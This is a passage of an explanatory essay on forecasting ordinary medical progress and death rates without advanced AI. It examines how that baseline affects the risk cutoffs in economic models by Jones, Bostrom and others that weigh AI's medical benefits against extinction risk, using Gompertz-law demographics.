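# How fast medicine would progress without advanced AI, and why it matters for weighing AI's risks

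## Why a forecast of ordinary medicine enters the decision about AI

The medical baseline is how death rates would change through ordinary research, health care and public health without advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most or all scientific research itself. Demographers and pension planners have long forecast death rates for purposes unrelated to AI. These forecasts now also bear on whether governments and companies should slow the development of advanced AI, because one of the main arguments against slowing down rests on how many people would die in the meantime.

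In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which they keep up to date, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) put the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. If advanced AI could prevent many such deaths by finding cures that human researchers would reach only decades later, then more people die for every year it is delayed. Those lost lives, or years of life, have to be weighed against the danger that AI systems beyond human control kill everyone, which more time for safety research might reduce.

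### Counting the cost of delay

The journalist Kelsey Piper set out the argument in *The costs of caution* (2023), an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence that responded to a Twitter user's objection to calls for a moratorium on AI development. She put the number of deaths at about 150,000 a day. She reasoned that tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers are working today, while AI that surpassed them could run in hundreds of millions of copies, providing more than a thousand times the present research effort. She concluded that anyone who thinks a cure for cancer is possible by 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

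Commenters questioned Piper's step from researchers to cures. One noted that scientists came up with the covid vaccine very quickly, but human trials, manufacture and distribution took far longer. Another replied that the gain could be enormous even with such delays. If the AI came in 2035 and a cure for cancer needed several more years to reach patients, it could arrive in 2040 instead of 2200. Nearly all of that gain depends on the date of 2200, which Piper supposed without defending. If ordinary research were going to cure cancer by 2060, the same AI would bring the cure forward by 20 years rather than 160.

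Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that faster progress in AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted AI development to slow down, because she judged the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a similar toll, 170,000 deaths a day, but argues for less delay. Other writers had compared building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to the choice of a heart patient considering an operation that may kill him, when the disease will kill him without it. The expected pace of ordinary medicine matters to this choice because a patient whose doctors expect much better drugs within a few years has more reason to put off surgery than one whose doctors have nothing else to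 offer. Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both built formal models of such trade-offs.

### The gap between two paths

A death rate, or hazard, is the chance of dying within a year for those alive at its start. For a whole population it has the symbol m. The United Nations projections in INED's *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute, put it at about 7.7 per 1,000 for the world in 2026. Now let m₀ stand for the death rate on the medical baseline and m₁ for the rate after advanced AI has transformed medicine. In a population of N people, one year without the AI costs about

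N × (m₀ − m₁)

lives. Both rates lie in the future, so both need a forecast. The daily toll gives only today's value of m₀.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on this. At today's death rate, about 64 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate, delaying it by a year would mean 32 million additional deaths. But if ordinary medicine had already lowered the rate by a quarter by the time the AI could be ready, and the rate that AI could reach stayed the same, the delay would mean 16 million additional deaths. If AI could instead prevent practically every death, the same ordinary progress would reduce the additional deaths only from 64 million to 48 million. The baseline therefore matters more to people who expect a substantial but limited medical gain from AI than to those who expect it to abolish ageing.

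Total deaths from all causes set an upper limit on the lives that could be lost by delaying advanced AI, since reaching that limit would require AI to prevent every death from its first day. Published estimates sometimes exceed it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the loss from a decade's delay at nearly a billion lives. At the 2025 rate, about 630 million people die in a decade. The United Nations expects annual deaths to rise as the world's population ages, but they would have to average close to 100 million to reach the essay's total.

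Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose rapid development, hold in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the people it is supposed to cure, and that the search for treatments can go on without superintelligence. They think researchers have barely begun to exploit approaches such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and they expect narrowly focused AI to speed up the work. The Forum essay's author doubts that narrow tools can do so much. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that medical progress depends on whole industries. More spending on medical research in 1925, he says, would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the machines needed large plants for liquefying helium, which medical research alone would not have built. He expects far more from general-purpose AI agents that can replace workers across many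 jobs.

This is in effect a disagreement about how much medicine would progress without advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good deal of progress and the essay's author expects rather little, but neither gives a rate at which deaths would fall.

Both sides treat existing tools as separate from the technology in dispute. The medical baseline follows this convention, so it includes the AI that laboratories already use, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The drawback is that the newest data on drug discovery and death rates may already reflect some of the effect of AI.

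### From death rates to years of life

Years of life are a finer measure than a count of deaths, which gives the death of a child and the death of a 95-year-old the same weight, and even the best medicine only postpones a death. To calculate years of life from death rates, demographers need the rate at each age, because the rate for a whole population depends heavily on how old its members are. In the table from INED, Europe has 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people and Africa 7.5, yet life expectancy is 79.6 years in Europe and 64.4 in Africa. Europe's death rate is higher because its population is much older. For the same reason, demographers describe progress by the mortality improvement rate, the percentage by which death rates at given ages fall each year.

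Period life expectancy is the average length of life if today's death rates at each age never changed. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) explains that international organisations usually mean this figure when they write "life expectancy". The World Health Organization estimates that it was 73.3 years worldwide in 2023, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in a given year, taking into account later falls in death rates. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years that people now alive have left, and statisticians can calculate it on a period or cohort basis.

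In projections released in May 2026, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the example of a UK woman who is 26 in 2026. On the period basis, which assumes that women's death rates at every age stay at their 2026 levels, she has 58.0 years left. On the cohort basis, which uses the death rates projected for each year as she ages, such as the rate for 27-year-olds in 2027 and for 28-year-olds in 2028, she has 62.6 years left. The extra 4.6 years come entirely from assumed future progress.

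The assumed rate of progress matters more for a newborn because it applies over more years. Girls born in the UK in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2. The cohort figure falls to 87.1 with slower assumed progress and rises to 94.0 with faster progress. That 6.9-year range equals the gap between the period figure and the central cohort figure. The ONS warned in an earlier explanation of its methods that such assumptions will inevitably turn out wrong to some degree.

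Leaving out future progress is also an assumption, and in the past it has been a bad one. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, period life expectancy at birth is some 8 to 10 years lower than cohort life expectancy, which is still partly a projection. The demographers Goldstein and Wachter found that current period life expectancy in the industrialised world matches the life expectancy of people born some 40 to 50 years earlier. If gains in life expectancy are now slowing, the error from ignoring them will shrink, but it will disappear only if death rates stop changing.

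### Whose lives count

How much this should influence a decision about AI depends on one's ethical view, and Bostrom's earlier work shows how far such views can diverge. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) considered what a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, should think about the speed of technological progress. He estimated that the stars of the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10²³ human beings at a time. Each second that humanity delays settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

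Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though that argument seems to favour the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can bring about last years or decades. If a billion-year future starts 10 million years late, it loses one per cent of its value, the same expected loss as from one additional percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower the risk by a single point. For someone who reasons this way, the medical baseline is almost irrelevant, because no plausible forecast of death rates over the coming decades could change a comparison of that size.

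The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction harms the people it kills but not those it prevents from being born. Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, which he called a large disaster, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. He also noted that if some of those people might live long enough to benefit from radically better technology, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper works out that trade-off for AI.

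The Forum essay reaches much the same comparison without the person-affecting view. It argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of their own, so the cosmos would not stay empty. It therefore compares the eight billion people alive today with the lives that faster medicine would save. It favours a year's delay that would lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but opposes a decade's delay that would lower it by one point.

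One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 83 million expected deaths among people now alive, and a decade of ordinary mortality to about 630 million. Counting lives alone, a decade's delay would lose more lives than it saved only if advanced AI would prevent more than about one in eight of the deaths that would still occur if medicine progressed without it. The refusal takes this for granted. Many people would find it easy to believe, but it depends on how death rates would change with and without advanced AI, and the essay examines neither.

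Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper have mostly attacked its ethical view rather than its forecast. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the exclusive attention to people alive today reckless, especially from an author who did so much to make the far future a moral concern. Häggström cares about future generations, as he thinks many people do, and the paper's calculations leave out that preference. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, since he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Commenters on the online version of the paper similarly objected that ordinary people want their children to flourish and the world to continue, and that a tally of life-years captures neither wish.

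Bostrom says in the paper that he adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause". In the online discussion, Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He regards it as one component of a more complex ethics, worth analysing separately, and pointed out that governments in practice give little weight to people not yet conceived. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

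That reply seems right, and it is a strong reason not to use the person-affecting calculation as the only guide to policy. But the calculation still has some use, because most people who care about the future also care whether their parents live another ten years. Anyone who gives that second concern some weight has to ask how much of the help expected from AI would have come from ordinary medicine anyway.

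## How two leading models treat death rates

Formal models of whether to accept AI's risks compare the death rate without AI to a lower rate with it, and the gap between the two largely determines how much risk is worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI might halve the death rate, while Bostrom supposes that AI might divide it by 35. In their main calculations, both assume that the death rate would stay constant without AI.

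### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

In a paper, Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The final version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

Jones's first model leaves out medicine. AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year for as long as society uses it, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much people value staying alive compared with becoming richer. Jones starts from a standard American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so he values a year of life at about six years' consumption.

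How long the society should run the AI also depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. With γ = 1, Jones's society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% risk for a 57% rise. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should never turn the AI on. Jones says he made up both annual risks for illustration.

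Death rates enter in his second model, where society either adopts AI for good or never does. Adoption brings a single, immediate probability of extinction, δ. An imaginary planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each future date, giving less weight to later dates. If consumption today counts as 1, total welfare comes to

U(g, m) = N₀ × [ ū/(ρ − b + m) − 1/((γ − 1)(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)) ]

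Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, m the death rate, b the birth rate, N₀ the present population, ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and ū the ceiling on one person's well-being in a year. The part with ū is what the future would be worth if everyone always lived at that ceiling. The part after the minus sign is the shortfall, which shrinks as growth speeds up.

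The planner should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × U(g₁, m₁) is greater than U(g₀, m₀), where 0 marks the world without AI and 1 the world with it. This gives the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile:

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g₁, m₁)

Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He sets ρ − b at 1% and keeps the value of a year of life at six years' consumption. With γ = 2, these values put the ceiling ū at 7, and welfare per person without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10% but doesn't change the death rate, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. Growth five times as fast raises welfare by only 5%, and the cutoff is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the cutoff rises to 29.0%.

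Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, and for an extreme case in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once:

| γ | 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 10% growth, death rate falls to 0.5% | Infinite consumption, death rate stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
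| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones calls the effect of halving the death rate "the surprise" in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

### Why longer life counts for so much

With γ = 2, people in Jones's model already have six sevenths of the highest possible well-being, so even infinite wealth could improve each year of life by only a sixth. A lower death rate adds years of life, each worth about as much as the last. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would produce a cutoff of about 26%, most of the 29.0%.

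Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units". If people face an annual chance m of dying from ordinary causes and an annual chance δ of dying in an AI catastrophe, their chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the example of a person who dies either of cancer or because of AI, and who has reason to care only about the total risk.

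For Jones's planner, the death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Notes on a talk by Jones at Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series, link this equivalence to the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could justify lower cutoffs.

Jones's result also depends on his assumption that the birth rate stays constant. When the death rate falls, the population therefore grows faster for ever, and the planner counts the well-being of all the additional people. If the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point, ρ − b + m would stay at 2% and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. Jones anticipates this objection with an example in which the same number of people are born every year but each lives twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount the future would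 accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. But the population grows in this example too, to twice its size. If longer lives replaced new ones instead, a planner who cares only about total well-being would gain nothing.

Only the difference ρ − b enters the formula, so Jones's 1% could equally describe a planner who ignores births and discounts the future by 1% a year. Such a planner takes a person-affecting view, counting the well-being of people now alive until the last of them dies, and arrives at exactly the same cutoffs.

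More concern for the distant future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings no medical gain, but less cautious if AI halves the death rate. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1% without the medical gain, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% with it. At the lower ρ − b, halving the death rate cuts the sum ρ − b + m from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future with AI roughly eleven times as valuable.

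This seems to contradict Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" that a utilitarian should accept enormous delays for a little more safety. The conclusions differ because Bostrom compares an earlier and a later start to the same great future, while Jones's planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever. In Jones's model, refusing the risk therefore means keeping the higher death rate forever.

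### The death rate that stays at 1%

Jones uses a constant-hazard model, in which the chance of dying is the same at every age, so life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate. An annual death rate of 1% gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and 0.5% gives 200. Real death rates climb steeply with age, so these figures are rough approximations of actual lifespans.

It matters more for the medical baseline that m₀ never falls. In Jones's world without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, so after a century people are more than seven times as rich, but they still die at a rate of 1% a year. Jones's earlier work with Robert Hall gives a reason to doubt this. As Bostrom notes, they argued in 2007 that people in richer societies get less and less from additional consumption, while extra years of life keep their value, so such societies devote a growing share of income to health. If any of that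 spending works, m₀ should fall as incomes rise. Welfare without AI would then be higher than Jones calculates, and the cutoff would be lower for any given death rate with AI.

Jones says his model is meant to show which assumptions matter, not to settle whether to shut down AI. A constant death rate is a reasonable simplification for that purpose. But his main finding is that the conclusion depends heavily on the difference between m₀ and m₁, so anyone using the 25–30% cutoffs to argue about policy needs a forecast for m₀ as well as a guess about m₁.

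Jones shows that a higher death rate, m₀, somewhat raises the cutoff for infinite consumption even if AI brings no medical benefit, because ordinary growth takes time to make people richer and is worth less to them if they die sooner.

### Bostrom's choice between now and never

Bostrom's first, simpler calculation leaves out consumption and discounting, and counts only the years of life that people now alive can expect. He puts the average without superintelligence at 40 years. He gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. That life expectancy is based on today's death rates, so the 40 years include no future medical progress.

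Bostrom supposes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation treatments could keep everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At 0.07% a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this assumption cautious because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

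If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%. In general the cutoff is

1 − m₁/m₀

where m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Bostrom also gives a version that allows for the quality of life, 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀), in which q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year before and after superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, it would be 67%.

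Bostrom's formula is closely related to Jones's. Without the consumption term, Jones's cutoff is 1 − (ρ − b + m₁)/(ρ − b + m₀), which is 25% when the death rate halves. If ρ − b is zero, this becomes Bostrom's formula and gives 50%. The difference between 50% and 97% is entirely due to Bostrom's much more optimistic view of what AI could do for medicine.

In the working paper, Bostrom concludes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the version on an online forum, he says only that this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits the model better, because the 97% figure follows from an assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, for which nobody has direct evidence.

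### What waiting buys and what it costs

Few people who want to slow AI down want to do without it for ever. Bostrom therefore also asks when to launch, if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch takes place today, and let r be the rate at which research reduces it, so that after t years the probability is P = p₀e^(−rt). Someone alive today can then expect

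E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

years of life. The expression before the plus sign is the average number of years people live during the wait. The expression after it multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the average length of life after a successful launch.

At the best launch date, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E. Differentiating E with respect to t, setting the result to zero and simplifying gives

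rP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P)

The left side is what waiting buys. The product rP is the speed at which the probability of catastrophe is falling, while m₁ represents the ordinary life people enjoy during the wait, as a fraction of the long life they hope for. The right side is what waiting costs: the chance m₀ of dying in the meantime, multiplied by the chance 1 − P that the launch would have succeeded. Solving for P shows that people should launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Since P = p₀e^(−rt), the best waiting time is

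t* = (1/r) ln[ p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best waiting time is zero.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to just under 19%. About a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch, but an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch is still 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

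Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If it removed only 1% a year, the best choice would be to launch immediately, at a risk of 50%, because ordinary deaths during a delay would outweigh the slow gain in safety. Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wide range of values. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and longer waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. Never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly improves.

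In this formula, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. If m₀ is lower, fewer people die during the delay and people gain less from the launch, so the best date moves later. Bostrom's basic rule keeps m₀ at 2.5% a year however long the wait lasts, though he also tries scenarios in which it changes.

The best length of wait differs from person to person. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live would do best to wait about four months, and the average person 9.4 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, and people whose lives are going badly have an interest in an earlier launch. He argues that the best launch date would therefore be earlier under a policy with extra weight on the worst-off than under one where everyone's years count the same. He grants that the old may prefer to wait for the sake of their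 grandchildren, but thinks that the young may be in a hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Several refinements change the launch dates but not the overall pattern. Discounting future years at 3% leads to later launches, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next few decades. The launch should come sooner if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, and later if people value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth.

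Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. He expects researchers to learn most about safety in the first months after a highly capable system exists, when they can experiment on it. Under that assumption, the best course is often to develop the system quickly and then hold it back for a few months to a few years. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong in practice, including secret development and a temporary ban that becomes permanent, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

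### What other economists do with ordinary deaths

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's first model, in which the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case running it is no longer worthwhile. He also considers a six-month pause that would lower the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by up to 3.27% or lowers it by around 0.4%. He then calculates the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code for those results. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

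Houlden's model includes no medical progress in the world without AI. His result for consumption suggests that such progress would give people less reason to gamble on AI, because it would improve their prospects without it. Ordinary economic growth had only a modest effect for most of the values he tried. Falling death rates could well have a larger one, because additional years of life don't lose value in these models as quickly as additional consumption does.

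In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. In their central case, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This calculation leaves out medical gains. They agree that including such gains would make the risk more worth taking, but think the gains are tiny compared with the danger from AI. They estimate that if natural disasters were the only threat, humanity could expect to survive at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might reduce that by a factor of ten or a hundred, and AI without guaranteed safety would probably reduce it to decades. They add that AI could also make pathogens and nuclear war more dangerous.

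The comparison gives no reason to think that the medical gain in Jones's model is small, because the two rates measure different risks. Growiec and Prettner's rate is the chance that something other than AI kills all of humanity, which they put at no more than a few hundredths of 1% a year. Jones's m₀ is the chance that an individual dies, which he puts at 1% a year. Cancer and heart disease cause many individual deaths but add almost nothing to the risk of extinction.

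The same economists give a better reason for setting individual deaths aside in a second paper. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how the prospect of death makes people discount the future. Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies, and M the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct. Someone who cares only about themselves should multiply the value of next year's consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. For someone who cares about a whole family line, births can make up for deaths but not for extinction. If the family stays the same size, the multiplier is 1 − M, because a descendant will enjoy whatever the dead person would have enjoyed.

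They also consider the question in terms of genetic inheritance. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births only partly compensate for deaths, and the individual death rate still matters somewhat.

Their main conclusion is that, paradoxically, people who come to believe extinction is more likely have less reason to spend money on preventing it, because they discount the future more heavily, unless they are confident that the spending will work. For the medical baseline, the more useful result is that the importance of m depends on whose welfare counts. If a newborn fully replaces someone who dies, halving the death rate in a population of constant size achieves nothing, just as Jones's cutoff returned to 4.9% when births fell in step with deaths. If people care only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in a catastrophe. Most people are presumably somewhere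 in between. They want their family to continue, but they don't think a new grandchild replaces a grandmother who has died.

### The assumption behind spending on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers what to do if AI development goes ahead anyway. If each American life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. The best level of spending is lower than this suggests, because money can remove only part of the risk. In Jones's central case, the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The average across ten million simulations with varying assumptions is 8.1%, according to Jones's slides. All these figures ignore future generations.

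The model has no explicit death rate, but it does assume how long people will live. Jones takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left and supposes that the catastrophe, if it happens, will come in ten years. By then the person has 30 years left, so he lowers the value of the life at stake from $10 million to $7.5 million. This calculation makes no allowance for medical progress, from AI or any other source. Jones calls his value of life conservative because it leaves out the benefits of AI. It is also conservative because it leaves out progress in ordinary medicine. If a 50-year-old in ten years' time can expect to live longer than a 50-year-old today, a catastrophe would take more years from them, and preventing it would be worth more.

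## How falling death rates turn into longer lives

In the main models of Jones and Bostrom, a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old have the same chance of dying this year, though the 90-year-old's real chance is more than a hundred times higher. Accounting for this difference changes both how many years of life people gain when death rates fall and how many die during a delay.

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described the rise with age in 1825. Under the Gompertz law, the death rate at age x is

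μ(x) = a × e^(bx)

where a sets the general level of death rates and b sets how steeply they climb. In modern populations b is usually about 0.09 to 0.10, which means that an adult's death rate doubles every seven to eight years.

Recent American figures fit the law well. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports that, at that year's death rates, 93,763 of every 100,000 newborns would reach age 50 and 91,648 would reach 55. The average death rate between those ages is therefore −ln(91,648/93,763)/5, or 0.46% a year. The same calculation gives 1.0% at ages 60 to 65, 2.2% at 70 to 75, 6.0% at 80 to 85 and 18.8% at 90 to 95. The rate rises 41-fold over these 40 years of age, so b is ln(41)/40, or 0.093.

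The law is a good approximation for the ages at which most people die, but it does not fit exactly. In these tables, b is closer to 0.08 up to people's early seventies and closer to 0.11 after that. The law fails for children and young adults, who die mostly of causes unrelated to ageing. Demographers disagree about whether death rates keep rising exponentially at the oldest ages or begin to level off.

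### What halving death rates achieves

Suppose medicine divides the death rate at every adult age by k. The new death rate at age x is

a × e^(bx)/k = a × e^(b(x − ln(k)/b))

which is the old death rate of someone ln(k)/b years younger. Everyone now faces the risks of a younger person, so life expectancy rises by about ln(k)/b years. If death rates halve, k is 2 and the gain is ln(2)/0.093, or 7.5 years. It is 7.7 years if b is 0.09 and 6.9 if b is 0.10. Halving every rate in the American tables, including those for children, gives a similar answer: period life expectancy rises from 79.0 years to about 87.

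Asian Americans in the same tables are close to a real example. Between the ages of 50 and 75, they die at about half the national rate or a little less, and their life expectancy is 85.8 years, 6.8 more than the national figure. The match is partly luck, because their advantage shrinks after 80, and Arias and colleagues had to estimate their death rates at the oldest ages with a statistical model.

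A constant-hazard model gives very different results, even if it starts from the same life expectancy of 79 years:

| Fall in death rates at every age | Years gained under the Gompertz law (b = 0.093) | Years gained in a constant-hazard model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 79 |
| 90% | 25 | 711 |
| 99% | 50 | 7,821 |

The lower rows apply the Gompertz law well past the ages at which anyone has tested it, so they are only a rough guide. But they show why medicine extends life so much more in a constant-hazard model. Nobody ages in that model, so a person who survives this year faces the same risk of death next year, whereas under the Gompertz law the risk keeps doubling with age.

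This is how Jones gets from a life expectancy of 100 years to one of 200 by halving the death rate. Under the Gompertz law, adding 100 years would require death rates at every age to fall by a factor of e^(0.093 × 100), or about 11,000. Medicine could also reach 200 years by slowing ageing itself, which would reduce b. If b halved, the rise in death rates that now occurs between ages 30 and 90 would take 120 years instead of 60. Either change would be a far greater achievement than halving death rates. Jones's cutoffs of 25–30% for the risk worth taking are based on gaining about a century of life, so they don't apply if AI only halves actual death rates, which would add seven or eight years.

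Ordinary progress halved the American death rate between 1950 and 2019, after adjusting for age. The age-adjusted rate applies each year's death rates to a fixed mix of ages, so that the ageing of the population doesn't distort the trend. It fell from about 1,446 deaths per 100,000 people to about 715, an average decline of about 1% a year. The pandemic then pushed it up to 835.4 in 2020 and 879.7 in 2021, according to CDC's *Mortality in the United States, 2021*.

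### From yearly improvement to escape velocity

Dividing the annual rate of mortality improvement by b gives the approximate yearly gain in period life expectancy. If death rates at every age fall by 1% a year, life expectancy rises by about 0.01/0.093, or 0.11 years, each year. That is 1.1 years per decade, or 2.2 if death rates fall by 2% a year. In a constant-hazard model that starts with a life expectancy of 79 years, a decade of 1% annual improvement would add 8.4 years.

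The rule assumes that death rates fall by the same percentage at every adult age. Nearly all of the gain now has to come from lower death rates among the old. A 50-year-old American can expect another 32.0 years at 2024 death rates, so if nobody died before 50, life expectancy at birth would be 82.0 years, only three more than it is. Preventing every death before the age of five would add half a year. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* gives American life expectancy as 49.2 years in 1900 and 77.9 in 2007. Much of that rise came from saving the young, and rich countries can't repeat it. This helps explain why *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) links more than half of the slowdown it forecasts to trends among children under five.

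Over a lifetime, ageing raises a person's death rate while medical progress lowers it. Without progress, an ageing adult's death rate doubles every 7.5 years. If progress cuts the death rate at each age by 1% a year, the doubling takes 8.4 years, and at 5% a year it takes 17. The benefit grows faster than the rate of improvement because it depends on the gap between how fast ageing raises the death rate and how fast progress lowers it.

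If the gap closed altogether, a person's death rate would stop rising with age. This is longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least a year for each year that passes. The ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey proposed the idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004), an essay prompted in part by a radio debate. In the debate, the biologist David Sinclair suggested that medicine could extend human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who worried about much longer lives, replied that modest successes in science often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected, and de Grey agreed.

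Under the Gompertz law, a year of ageing multiplies a person's death rate by e^b. To keep that person's death rate constant, death rates at each age must fall by 1 − e^(−b) every year. That is 8.9% when b is 0.093, and between 8.6% and 9.5% over the usual range of b. American death rates would have to halve every seven and a half years, a decline about nine times as fast as the one between 1950 and 2019.

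Even then, people would keep the death rate they had when the progress began. Someone in their early fifties, with a death rate of 0.46% a year, could expect to live about another 220 years. Someone in their early seventies could expect 46 years, compared with 16.0 for a 70-year-old today. Someone in their early nineties could expect little more than five years, hardly better than now. Medicine that only kept pace with ageing would therefore do little for the oldest people, who would need treatments that lowered their death rates faster than ageing raised them, or that made them biologically younger.

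### Why curing one disease adds so little

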